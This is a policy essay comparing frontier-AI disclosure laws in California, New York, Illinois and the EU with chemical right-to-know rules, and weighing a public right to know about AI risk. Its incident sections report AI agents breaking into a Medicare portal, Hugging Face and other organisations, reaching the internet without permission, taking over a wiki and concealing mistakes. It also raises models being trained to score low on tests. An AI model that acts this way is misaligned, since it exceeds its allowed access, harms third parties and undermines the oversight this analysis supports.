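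Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

The EU's voluntary code of practice turns these duties into specific steps. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code gives them between 2 and 15 days to file a first incident report, depending on the harm. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

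The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation would be about 0.005% of that company's turnover, assuming one euro equals one dollar.

The table brings the main duties together. The state fines apply only to large developers.

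| Duty | Audience | Deadline | Maximum sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Public | In force in California; from January 1, 2027, in New York and January 1, 2028, in Illinois | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Report with each new model | Public | At or before release | Same state fines |
| Summary of risks from internal use | State officials | Every three months, or on another schedule | Same state fines |
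| Critical safety incident | State officials | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. All: 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same state fines |
| Audit (Illinois) | Public and state officials, both with redactions | Yearly from 2028, published within 30 days of receipt | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration (New York and Illinois) | State officials, with a public list of names | Before operating in the state, from January 1, 2027 | $1,000 a day |
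| Notice of whistleblower rights (California and Illinois) | Covered employees | On permanent display, or in writing every year | California: lawsuit by the employee |
| Training-data summary (EU) | Public | When the model goes on the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Serious incident (EU) | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The first year in California

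California's emergency office had not yet released its official reporting system when the law took effect. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, written for companies' lawyers in early 2026, explains that the office was giving out contact details for reports in the meantime.

Under SB 53, the first incident totals are due from January 1, 2027, together with the Attorney General's first anonymised summary of employees' reports. If a developer reported an incident in March 2027, it would probably appear in California's and New York's totals in January 2028. Illinois's first report isn't due until January 2029, almost two years after the incident.

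Outsiders can easily check whether a company has posted a framework and published a report with each new model. But if a company reports no incidents, they can't tell whether it had none, decided that its incidents fell outside the definition, or broke the law. A year without a well-known prosecution would therefore be weak evidence of compliance.

The published documents are also weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, although not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient, so most of them would probably have published something in 2026 without the law. Better evidence would be a developer keeping an inconvenient promise because it had become enforceable, but that is much harder to observe.

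### California's new rules for auditors

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said the industry should not evaluate its own work.

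CBS News describes these laws as concerning who auditors are and how they should work, whereas Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. The laws could still improve the Illinois audits. SB 315 calls for auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but these hardly exist for frontier AI. California's registry could give developers a pool of qualified auditors and make it harder to choose a friendly but inexperienced one.

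### Could Washington override the states?

Congress could change these disclosure rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but it can make them more expensive to enforce. The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary, so companies won't be fined for ignoring it, though they may be embarrassed.

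The states have prepared for a federal system to operate alongside their own. California and New York officials may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict, though New York officials would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has called for strong national rules, so support for state and federal regulation can overlap. A federal law could raise the states' standards or replace them with weaker ones.

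### Is transparency enough?

John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute that named particular tests in 2025 might well now require obsolete ones. Under SB 53, a developer can update its tests at any time, and it must legally do whatever it has promised.

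Singer and colleagues defend a similar position, which they call "trust but verify". The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that officials are told enough about serious incidents. Some of them have a stake in the approach. Singer helped write the 2025 report that first proposed it, one of his co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives the incident reports.

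In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that disclosures will be verified, because enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of SB 53 largely supports this objection. It requires no audit and gives officials no right to inspect a developer or see what it has redacted. Its narrow definition of a covered employee makes the problem worse, because fewer people get the new whistleblower protection.

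Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames industry lobbying for weakening the bill and reports that provisions on safety and liability were traded away. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, so developers don't oppose every addition, though an audit of promises they wrote themselves is one of the easier ones to accept.

Bailey's argument doesn't really answer this criticism. A legislature can reasonably decline to write technical rules for a fast-changing technology and still pay someone to check what companies say. Illinois has done roughly this, though it requires the companies to pay for the checking.

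This approach can also reward vagueness, which audits can't fix. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model above a certain danger threshold until two outside teams have failed to break its safeguards, while another promises only "appropriate safeguards". If both release a model after one hurried outside test, the first has clearly broken its framework and could be fined, while the second may have done nothing unlawful. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. New York's demand for detail counters that incentive, and its office could issue rules on how much detail is enough.

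Singer and colleagues also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which might make models improve very quickly. Much of that work would happen inside a company before release, when SB 53 requires no transparency report. Officials would depend on the internal-use summaries, which developers submit every three months unless they have chosen a different schedule.

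## How do the AI laws compare with what made right-to-know laws work?

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require regular reports and fine large developers that don't file them, but they lack most of the other features that have helped disclosure work elsewhere. Most importantly, they don't require a figure that people could use to compare developers, as they can compare factories by the pounds of a chemical each releases. Developers write their own safety frameworks, which can't be used to rank them.

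### What makes disclosure change behaviour

The tests in this section come mainly from *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which examines eighteen disclosure policies, from company accounts to restaurant hygiene grades. According to the book, for disclosure to work, the people who receive the information must change what they do because of it, and the company must then notice that change and respond in the way policymakers wanted.

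Their best example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window since 1998. Diners see an A, B or C as they choose where to eat. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue while those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses.

Disclosure of medical errors worked much less well. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) explain in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that it can take an expert investigation to tell an error from a bad outcome that nobody caused. Few people are present when errors happen. Most patients also ignored hospital report cards and relied on their doctors' advice. California's incident rules for AI have a similar weakness, because the developer may be the only one who knows that a model deceived it.

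These cases and the chemical record suggest seven tests for a disclosure law:

- a common unit, because users can't reward the better company unless they can tell which one it is;
- regular reports, because an old figure may describe a danger that has since changed;
- an identified user who can act, because publication alone costs a company nothing;
- intermediaries such as journalists and campaign groups, because few people will analyse raw data themselves;
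- verification, because a company that can safely misreport has less need to improve;
- a sanction for silence, because the worst companies have the most to gain from not reporting;
- a way to revise what the law covers, because companies may switch to dangers it omits.

| Test | TRI | Proposition 65 | State AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common unit | Pounds of each chemical | None on the label, though a daily dose decides whether it needs one | None |
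| Regular reports | Every July | None | With each new model, plus a yearly review of the framework |
| User able to act | State governments and, less clearly, neighbours | Shoppers and corporate buyers | Officials and business customers |
| Intermediaries | Newspapers, campaign groups, state analysts | Private plaintiffs, product certifiers | Researchers and journalists, who have to work from prose |
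| Verification | No routine audit | Plaintiffs can test products | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028, none in California or New York |
| Sanction for silence | Daily fines and citizen suits | Daily fines and private suits | Fines, but only for large developers |
| Revising the list | The EPA can add chemicals, and anyone may petition it | Findings by other expert bodies add chemicals | Kinds of risk fixed in statute, though New York can add duties by rule |

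Neither chemical law passes every test. Proposition 65 has strong enforcement, but its label doesn't let shoppers compare products. In their 2004 paper, Fung and colleagues don't count warnings as transparency, because a warning gives people an expert's conclusion without the facts they would need to reach their own. The TRI has the best unit but poor verification. A law can therefore influence companies without routine audits, but outsiders then struggle to tell real reductions from changes that exist only on paper.

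### Ranking factories and ranking frameworks

Suppose one plant reports releasing 20,000 pounds of toluene and another reports 5,000. Anyone can see that the first released four times as much, and next year's reports will show whether it has improved.

Suppose one AI developer promises not to release a model if its own safety team judges that the model would give novices "significant" help in making a pathogen. Another promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a biology test the developer wrote itself. Both promises could appear in a lawful framework. An outsider can't tell which is stricter without knowing what the first developer's team considers significant and how hard the second developer's test is. If the first developer rewords its promise next year and the second replaces its test, outsiders can't tell whether either has become more careful.

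The reports released with new models contain more numbers than the frameworks do, but developers choose their own tests and often describe them too briefly for anyone to repeat. The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks companies by how much they disclose, not by how dangerous their models are.

Reporting in a common unit can still mislead people. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, without becoming healthier. Similarly, a plant that stops releasing a lot of toluene but starts releasing a little arsenic reports lower total releases in the TRI without necessarily doing less harm.

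Companies also manage the figures that people watch. Fung and colleagues describe a study of quarterly earnings in which far more companies than expected reported a profit of exactly zero. Almost none reported a small loss, because investors react badly even to trivial losses. If a law attached serious consequences to scoring 60% on a biology test, many models might score 58%. A developer could train a model to do badly on those questions without making it any less dangerous.

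A single official danger score would therefore be premature. But developers could already report simpler quantities in a common form, such as how long outside testers had with a model and what share of their attacks got past its safeguards. Like the pounds of toluene that factories report under right-to-know laws, these figures wouldn't measure the total risk.

### Free-form disclosure in practice

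A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The first summaries offer some early evidence of what companies write when they can choose the format. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines these summaries and compares the goals of such laws with what they require companies to disclose.

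OpenAI posted a short document listing broad sources, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google used one brief statement for services ranging from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail, but the researchers judged that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that could explain such results. The first is between a law's goals and its requirements. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs a way to submit the text and get a yes or no. No current law requires this. The legislature also made AB 2013 vaguer, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" after industry objections.

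The second gap is in enforcement. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A full summary could also give copyright owners evidence for a much larger claim, so a company may be better off publishing a vague one. SB 53 names an enforcer and sets much higher fines, but developers still have a reason to be vague, because a frank account of a failed safety test could help someone who later sued.

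Nutrition labels, which advocates often propose as a model for AI, have had the same enforcement problem. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A standard format can make wrong numbers look comparable, though the 48% figure is too old to describe food labels now.

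The third gap is that disclosure may not lead companies to behave better. If every capable model has trained on copyrighted work, a customer who objects has no alternative. Companies may also find it safer to disclose too much. When American food labels had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products began listing it, because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty than under-reporting. Proposition 65 encourages needless warnings for the same reason.

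The paper mainly analyses legal texts and gives examples. It didn't measure whether anyone used the summaries, so it is better evidence of what AB 2013 allows companies to write than of the law's effects.

### Who could use the reports?

Fung and colleagues recommend that disclosures come as often as the danger changes. A yearly report suits a factory that uses the same chemicals for years. For AI, reporting on each new or substantially changed model works better than reporting on a fixed date. But a company can use a more capable model internally for months before it has to publish anything about it.

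The public also needs to be able to act on the information. In 2002 the Bush administration introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorist threats, and each time the threat level rose, millions of Americans were left unsure how to protect themselves. An announcement that an AI model had crossed a danger threshold could easily leave people just as unsure.

A business choosing between models is in a better position to act on the information, especially before it signs a contract. State officials can act too, and the best evidence that the Toxics Release Inventory worked comes from states that used its data to set targets. California, New York and Illinois give officials more information about internal use and incidents than they give the public, but they haven't set comparable targets for reducing risk.

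Most other people will depend on intermediaries. Shen and colleagues want disclosures written for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else. But intermediaries have their own aims, and Fung and colleagues warn that they may exaggerate. Comparable data would make exaggeration easier to spot.

Letting customers compare AI developers could also give some developers a reason to support stronger rules. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems that improved over time had strong groups representing users, information that people could understand, and benefits for at least some of the companies that disclosed. A careful AI developer gains little from disclosure if customers can't use the information to compare it with less careful developers.

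### Checks and penalties

Anyone can buy a product covered by Proposition 65 and send it to a laboratory. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but they need the company's records to check what an earlier version did in the company's own tests. Only Illinois will require an auditor to examine those records.

The AI laws' fines are smaller than they look. California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is about the same as the fine a far smaller company can face under EPCRA for filing a factory's release report two weeks late, which is just over $1 million. An AI developer may worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

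### What companies tell investors about AI harm

Investors are a much better-defined audience than the public. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies report regularly, professional analysts read the reports, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. Investors can respond to what is disclosed by selling their shares. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

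Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested whether companies had disclosed such risks before their AI systems caused harm (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the harm.

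| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings didn't mention before or afterwards.

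The difference between those two cases is typical. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws. They did so for only 2% of harms to society, which include damage to the supply of information, to democracy and to the distribution of power.

Only 1% of the harms to society matched an earlier disclosure, and this isn't just because companies disclose few types of risk. When the researchers randomly reassigned the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 29% matched on average.

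Disclosure is becoming more common. The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But one general sentence about inaccurate chatbots could count as a match for every later incident of that type. Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology or harm involved, and companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

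Cybersecurity disclosures suggest that more warnings may not mean better information. Companies that disclosed cyber risk used to be more likely to have a breach later. After the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2011, companies began disclosing the risk regardless of their exposure, and disclosure became a weaker predictor of breaches. Over-labeling can apparently happen even in documents written for professionals.

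The study covers only companies registered with the commission, so it leaves out OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The databases rely on news reports, so they miss harms that no journalist covered. The researchers also couldn't observe what each incident cost, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost too little to matter to investors or whether the company should have disclosed it.

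The first explanation seems likely for many of the harms to society. A person who suffers discrimination may be able to sue, but the public has no similar claim for the loss of a healthy press. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore support "double materiality", under which companies would also disclose serious harms to other people that cost shareholders nothing. Governments could instead fine companies for those harms, which would make the harms matter to investors.

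Shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth, even in a catastrophe. If a company worth $100 billion causes a disaster that costs $500 billion, its shareholders lose at most $100 billion, so a filing that described their risk perfectly would still leave out four-fifths of the damage.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Companies also discuss AI in sustainability reports, policies and other documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model recorded which of the same 24 AI risks each company acknowledged, and people reviewed every result.

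Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Forty-one of the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, the most common risk. Four acknowledged the risk of dangerous capabilities, and none of the 100 mentioned the danger that competition might lead companies to neglect safety.

The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts. They found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Among 13 developers of general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of the people who built or use it.

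Whether a company acknowledges a risk doesn't show how well it manages that risk. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed companies, and most of the documents date from early 2026 or before. The experts could also be wrong about severity, since many of these harms haven't happened.

A perhaps more useful finding is that 71 of the 100 largest companies described measures to reduce AI risk but rarely said which risk a measure addressed. A chemical data sheet would have the same fault if it recommended gloves without naming the hazard.

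Saeri and colleagues suggest that all large companies report on three sets of risks: a few common ones, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks; those to which their industry is most vulnerable; and those they are responsible for as developers or users of AI. This requirement would apply to banks and hospitals that the frontier laws do not cover.

### The case for starting with imperfect disclosure

Early TRI data was crude too, and companies only had to estimate their releases. If Congress had waited for accurate measurements, it might never have passed the law.

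Climate reporting also began badly. Companies first described their emissions and climate risks inconsistently, according to Saeri and colleagues. In 2017, an international task force published common recommendations, which governments later drew on for mandatory standards. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to disclose their emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors.

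Starting with flexible rules is easier to justify for AI than for either of the others, because researchers still disagree about what to measure. Free-form frameworks let developers try different methods, and regulators can later adopt the ones that work.

This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a less convincing one for accepting any format. The TRI began with pounds, and climate reporting could count tonnes of carbon dioxide. Researchers could find mistakes in the early reports because they contained figures to check. Regulators might learn much less from ten years of differently written AI frameworks.

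The frameworks also may not improve over time. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken than to improve. Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices to shape its approach for years. Those choices include how much detail frameworks need and how officials sort incident reports.

### What regulators could add by rule

Regulators could standardise the form and leave developers free to choose the tests. New York's new office is the best placed to do this, because it can make rules. It could require:

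- a table listing each test, the exact model tested, whether its safeguards were on, the result and the company's danger threshold;
- the time and access that outside testers had;
- the risk that each safeguard addresses;
- an explicit entry where the developer has no reliable result;
- one public website for all the reports, in a format that software can read.

It could also make tests comparable over time. A developer that replaced a test would run both versions once on the same model and publish both results. If that model scored 70% on the old test and 40% on the new one, readers would know that a later model's score of 40% on the new test did not mean it was safer.

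The European Union already has a template for summaries of training data, and Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries. California would probably need legislation to require a similar form, since its emergency office lacks New York's rule-making power. Even without such a law, a developer that had completed New York's form would have little reason to write a different report for California.

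A more demanding form would probably face a legal challenge. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that having to publish even a summary of its training data would reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. New York could reduce that risk by asking about tests and safeguards instead of training methods, and by allowing justified redactions.

Some of the missing features would probably need a new statute, including private lawsuits, larger fines and compulsory audits in California and New York. No rule can require a common measure of catastrophic risk until researchers have developed one. Even without that measure, a standard form would let readers see, for example, that one developer gave outside testers three weeks with the safeguards off, while another gave them two days with the safeguards on.

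## Would a public right to know about frontier AI risk be workable?

A public right to know about frontier AI would be workable for incidents and for a few basic facts about tests and the models that companies use internally. It would be much harder to apply to what companies and their leaders believe about the chance of catastrophe. These four kinds of information have different readers, and outsiders can check some much more easily than others.

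The state laws already require disclosure of some of this information, but incident reports and summaries of internal use go to officials and are exempt from public records requests. A right to know would make part of that material public.

### Incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

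In July, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the Australian record, using Australian time for the Medicare breach.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | June 19 | July 11–12 |
| OpenAI's discovery | By August 12 | July 20 |
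| OpenAI's notice to those affected | September 10 | July 21 |
| Public disclosure | September 24 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |

OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident at least 29 days before that. The public learned of it 97 days after the breach.

EPCRA requires a factory to notify officials immediately after a reportable leak, by telephone, by radio or in person. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours. The chemical rule would have improved both the speed of the notice and the way OpenAI delivered it.

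The comparison is less useful for the 54 days before August 12, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. A plant operator will usually notice a large leak quickly, but OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking back through billions of test and training runs. Immediate publication would also be a mistake in some cases. People near a gas leak need to take shelter at once, but news of an unrepaired software flaw could help other attackers.

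OpenAI came much closer to the chemical standard with Hugging Face, which it notified the day after making the connection. By then Hugging Face had already published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), within days of detecting the intrusion. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company didn't yet know which model was behind it. A victim can report an incident, but it may need the developer to explain what caused it.

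Earlier signs had also appeared in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in ways the company had not allowed. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance. This is why Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses. A written report in June would have given those leaders a better chance of recognising the problem, though it might not have prevented the breach.

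Anthropic also disclosed intrusions by its models at least three months after the earliest one. On July 30 it reported that the models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Those dates don't show how much of the delay came before Anthropic found the intrusions and how much came after. A duty of immediate notice would shorten only the second part. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months after they happened.

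None of these intrusions killed or injured anyone, so most would probably fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, and a public right limited to that definition would not have covered those.

### Who decides what counts?

On September 16, OpenAI introduced its own disclosure process and published reports on six earlier incidents. Any employee can flag a case (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

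These deadlines would be a clear improvement. According to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI published several of the six incidents 114 days after discovering them on May 25. But complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track, and the Medicare breach would probably have been one of them because it involved someone else's computer. Under the fixed deadlines, counted from August 12, OpenAI would have published it by August 20 or 28.

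OpenAI also decides which cases qualify for disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI explained that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

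That explanation may have been sincere, but the wiki's owner and readers had no say in it. The case also shows that outsiders can verify some incidents without the company's help, because agents leave traces on systems the developer doesn't control. To check an incident that happens entirely inside the company, they need access to the company's records.

Publishing incident counts could reward developers for reviewing less of their activity. Suppose two developers each run 10 million agent sessions a year. One reviews all of them and finds 20 intrusions. The other reviews a million, chosen at random, and finds five. The second developer reports fewer intrusions, but finding five in a tenth of its sessions suggests about 50 overall. Developers would need to report how much activity they reviewed along with any count.

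### Test results

In an announcement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, OpenAI distinguished misalignment incidents from the "misalignment properties" of its models. A test result describes a property, which is how a model tends to behave under particular conditions. Business customers can use these results to choose a model, but outsiders can repeat only some of the tests after release.

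Kolt and colleagues would share test results with governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive information only if it contributed some. A public right would remove that incentive to contribute, since everyone could read the results. This matters less if the law compels every developer to publish, though a foreign company outside the law's reach could still learn from its rivals without disclosing anything.

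A more serious danger is false reassurance. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers usually design tests to be repeatable under simplified conditions, while real attackers adapt. Risk models built on such tests also tend to cover only a few scenarios. If a developer estimates the yearly chance of three kinds of disaster at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1%, the total for those three is about 0.4%. A reader could easily mistake this minimum for the whole risk.

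Comparisons of safeguards may be more reliable than estimates of total damage. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still show the same safeguard reducing it most. A public report could therefore list the safeguards that made the largest difference in testing, and leave the estimate of total damage to specialists who can examine its assumptions.

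### Systems used only inside the company

The model that drove most of the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The public had no way of knowing it existed, and a disclosure law that applies only at release would not have required OpenAI to tell them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, has proposed a federal system for monitoring AI that companies use to build more AI. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that developers file confidential reports every quarter and report any major change within four business days. The reports would rely on figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI output that people review.

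The second figure could be informative even without technical details. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 changes to its software in one quarter and staff review 2,000 of them, or 20%. The next quarter the agents propose 50,000 changes and staff review 3,000, which is more than before but only 6% of the total.

A company could raise that share by having staff approve changes they barely read. ARI's proposal therefore also covers whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess changes and can intervene before they take effect. An examiner would have to judge this from records and interviews.

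Regulators could use the detailed reports, but the public would get only periodic totals for the industry and summaries about safety, testing and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive than the reports' other subjects. Full publication could also backfire, because a company that learned a rival had automated much of its research might cut its own checks to catch up.

I would also include in ARI's public summary whether the company is using an unreleased model that has crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. The answer would reveal little about how the company built the model, and outsiders would know to ask what safeguards the company was using.

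### What companies believe about catastrophe

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies held important information about risk but had little obligation to share it, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns outside the company.

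The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that barred criticism over risk, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked companies to let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risk public after other channels had failed.

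This demand was for employees' freedom to speak and would not have required a company to state its own beliefs. But relying on individuals gives the public an uneven picture. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he claimed that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial Express reports that several other former AI employees then spoke about their fears. The public still couldn't tell how many of their colleagues agreed.

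A law could instead require each developer to publish an internal estimate of risk. The law would have to define the event and the period. Developers might, for example, estimate the chance that one of their models contributes to more than 50 deaths in a single incident within a year. Jackson and colleagues recommend a less demanding approach, in which governments encourage developers to disclose the assumptions and evidence behind their risk models.

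One objection is that nobody can verify an estimate of something that hasn't happened. An examiner could at least check that the published estimate matched the one the company gave its board. This would be useful for detecting dishonest reporting, even though it wouldn't show whether the estimate was accurate.

Forecasts of more common events could provide some evidence of accuracy. A regulator could ask each developer for the probability that one of its models will break into an outside system in the next year, and then score the answer:

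score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a developer privately thinks the chance is 30%. If it reports 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it reports 5% to look safer, its expected score rises to about 0.27. Over many questions, a company that understated its risks would end up with a poor record. But a good record on break-ins wouldn't establish that the company could estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic.

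Another objection is that publishing risk estimates would penalise candid developers. A developer that admitted to a 5% chance of disaster could lose customers and face lawsuits, while a more reckless rival could report 0.1%. Companies might also stop writing estimates down, though a duty to produce them would address that. Jackson and colleagues support legal protection for good-faith disclosures. ARI would never penalise a truthful disclosure in itself, but would still hold developers responsible for their conduct. That is sensible, because a company shouldn't escape liability for a dangerous release by disclosing the risk beforehand. These measures wouldn't stop customers from choosing the rival with the lower estimate.

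The third objection is that lawyers would reduce every estimate to boilerplate. This is quite likely, since companies rarely made their warnings to investors more specific after an AI incident. Evasion would be harder if companies had to give a numerical range, the main reasons for it and what had changed since the last report. A company could still choose a range so wide that readers would learn almost nothing from it.

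An outside organisation could survey employees anonymously instead, but even honest answers could give a misleading average. If five of ten safety researchers put the risk at 2% and the other five put it at 20%, the average is 11%. If three of the more worried researchers then resign, the average falls to about 7%, although nobody has changed their mind.

For now, requiring developers to publish risk estimates would probably reward low numbers more than it would inform people. Developers could instead file their estimates and reasoning with a regulator, which would publish the range across the industry. With so few developers, readers might guess who gave the highest figure, but no company would have to publish its own. Either way, employees should have the freedom the 2024 letter asked for, because the case for it doesn't depend on agreement about probabilities.

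### Is the public the right audience?

The first argument against any public right to know is that individuals can't avoid the severe risks, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of disclosure seems to apply especially strongly.

Supporters of a public right can argue that if people can't decline a risk individually, they can consent to it only collectively, through elections and legislation, and they need information to do that well. This extends William Sage's democratic argument for disclosure. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, made a related point in September, saying that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

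Kolt and colleagues and ARI prefer that most sensitive information go to governments. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the ability to keep information secure, technical competence, independence and the power to act. Information released to the public can't be kept secure, and most people lack the technical competence, so regulators are the better audience for detailed test results and plans for future models. Kolt and colleagues would also keep commercially sensitive information about development from other companies.

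But sending information to an official doesn't ensure that it reaches the people who need it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI emailed Services Australia. One reason a ministerial adviser gave for briefing the institute was that "we will get asked when they were advised." Even the expectation of public questions seems to have put some pressure on officials.

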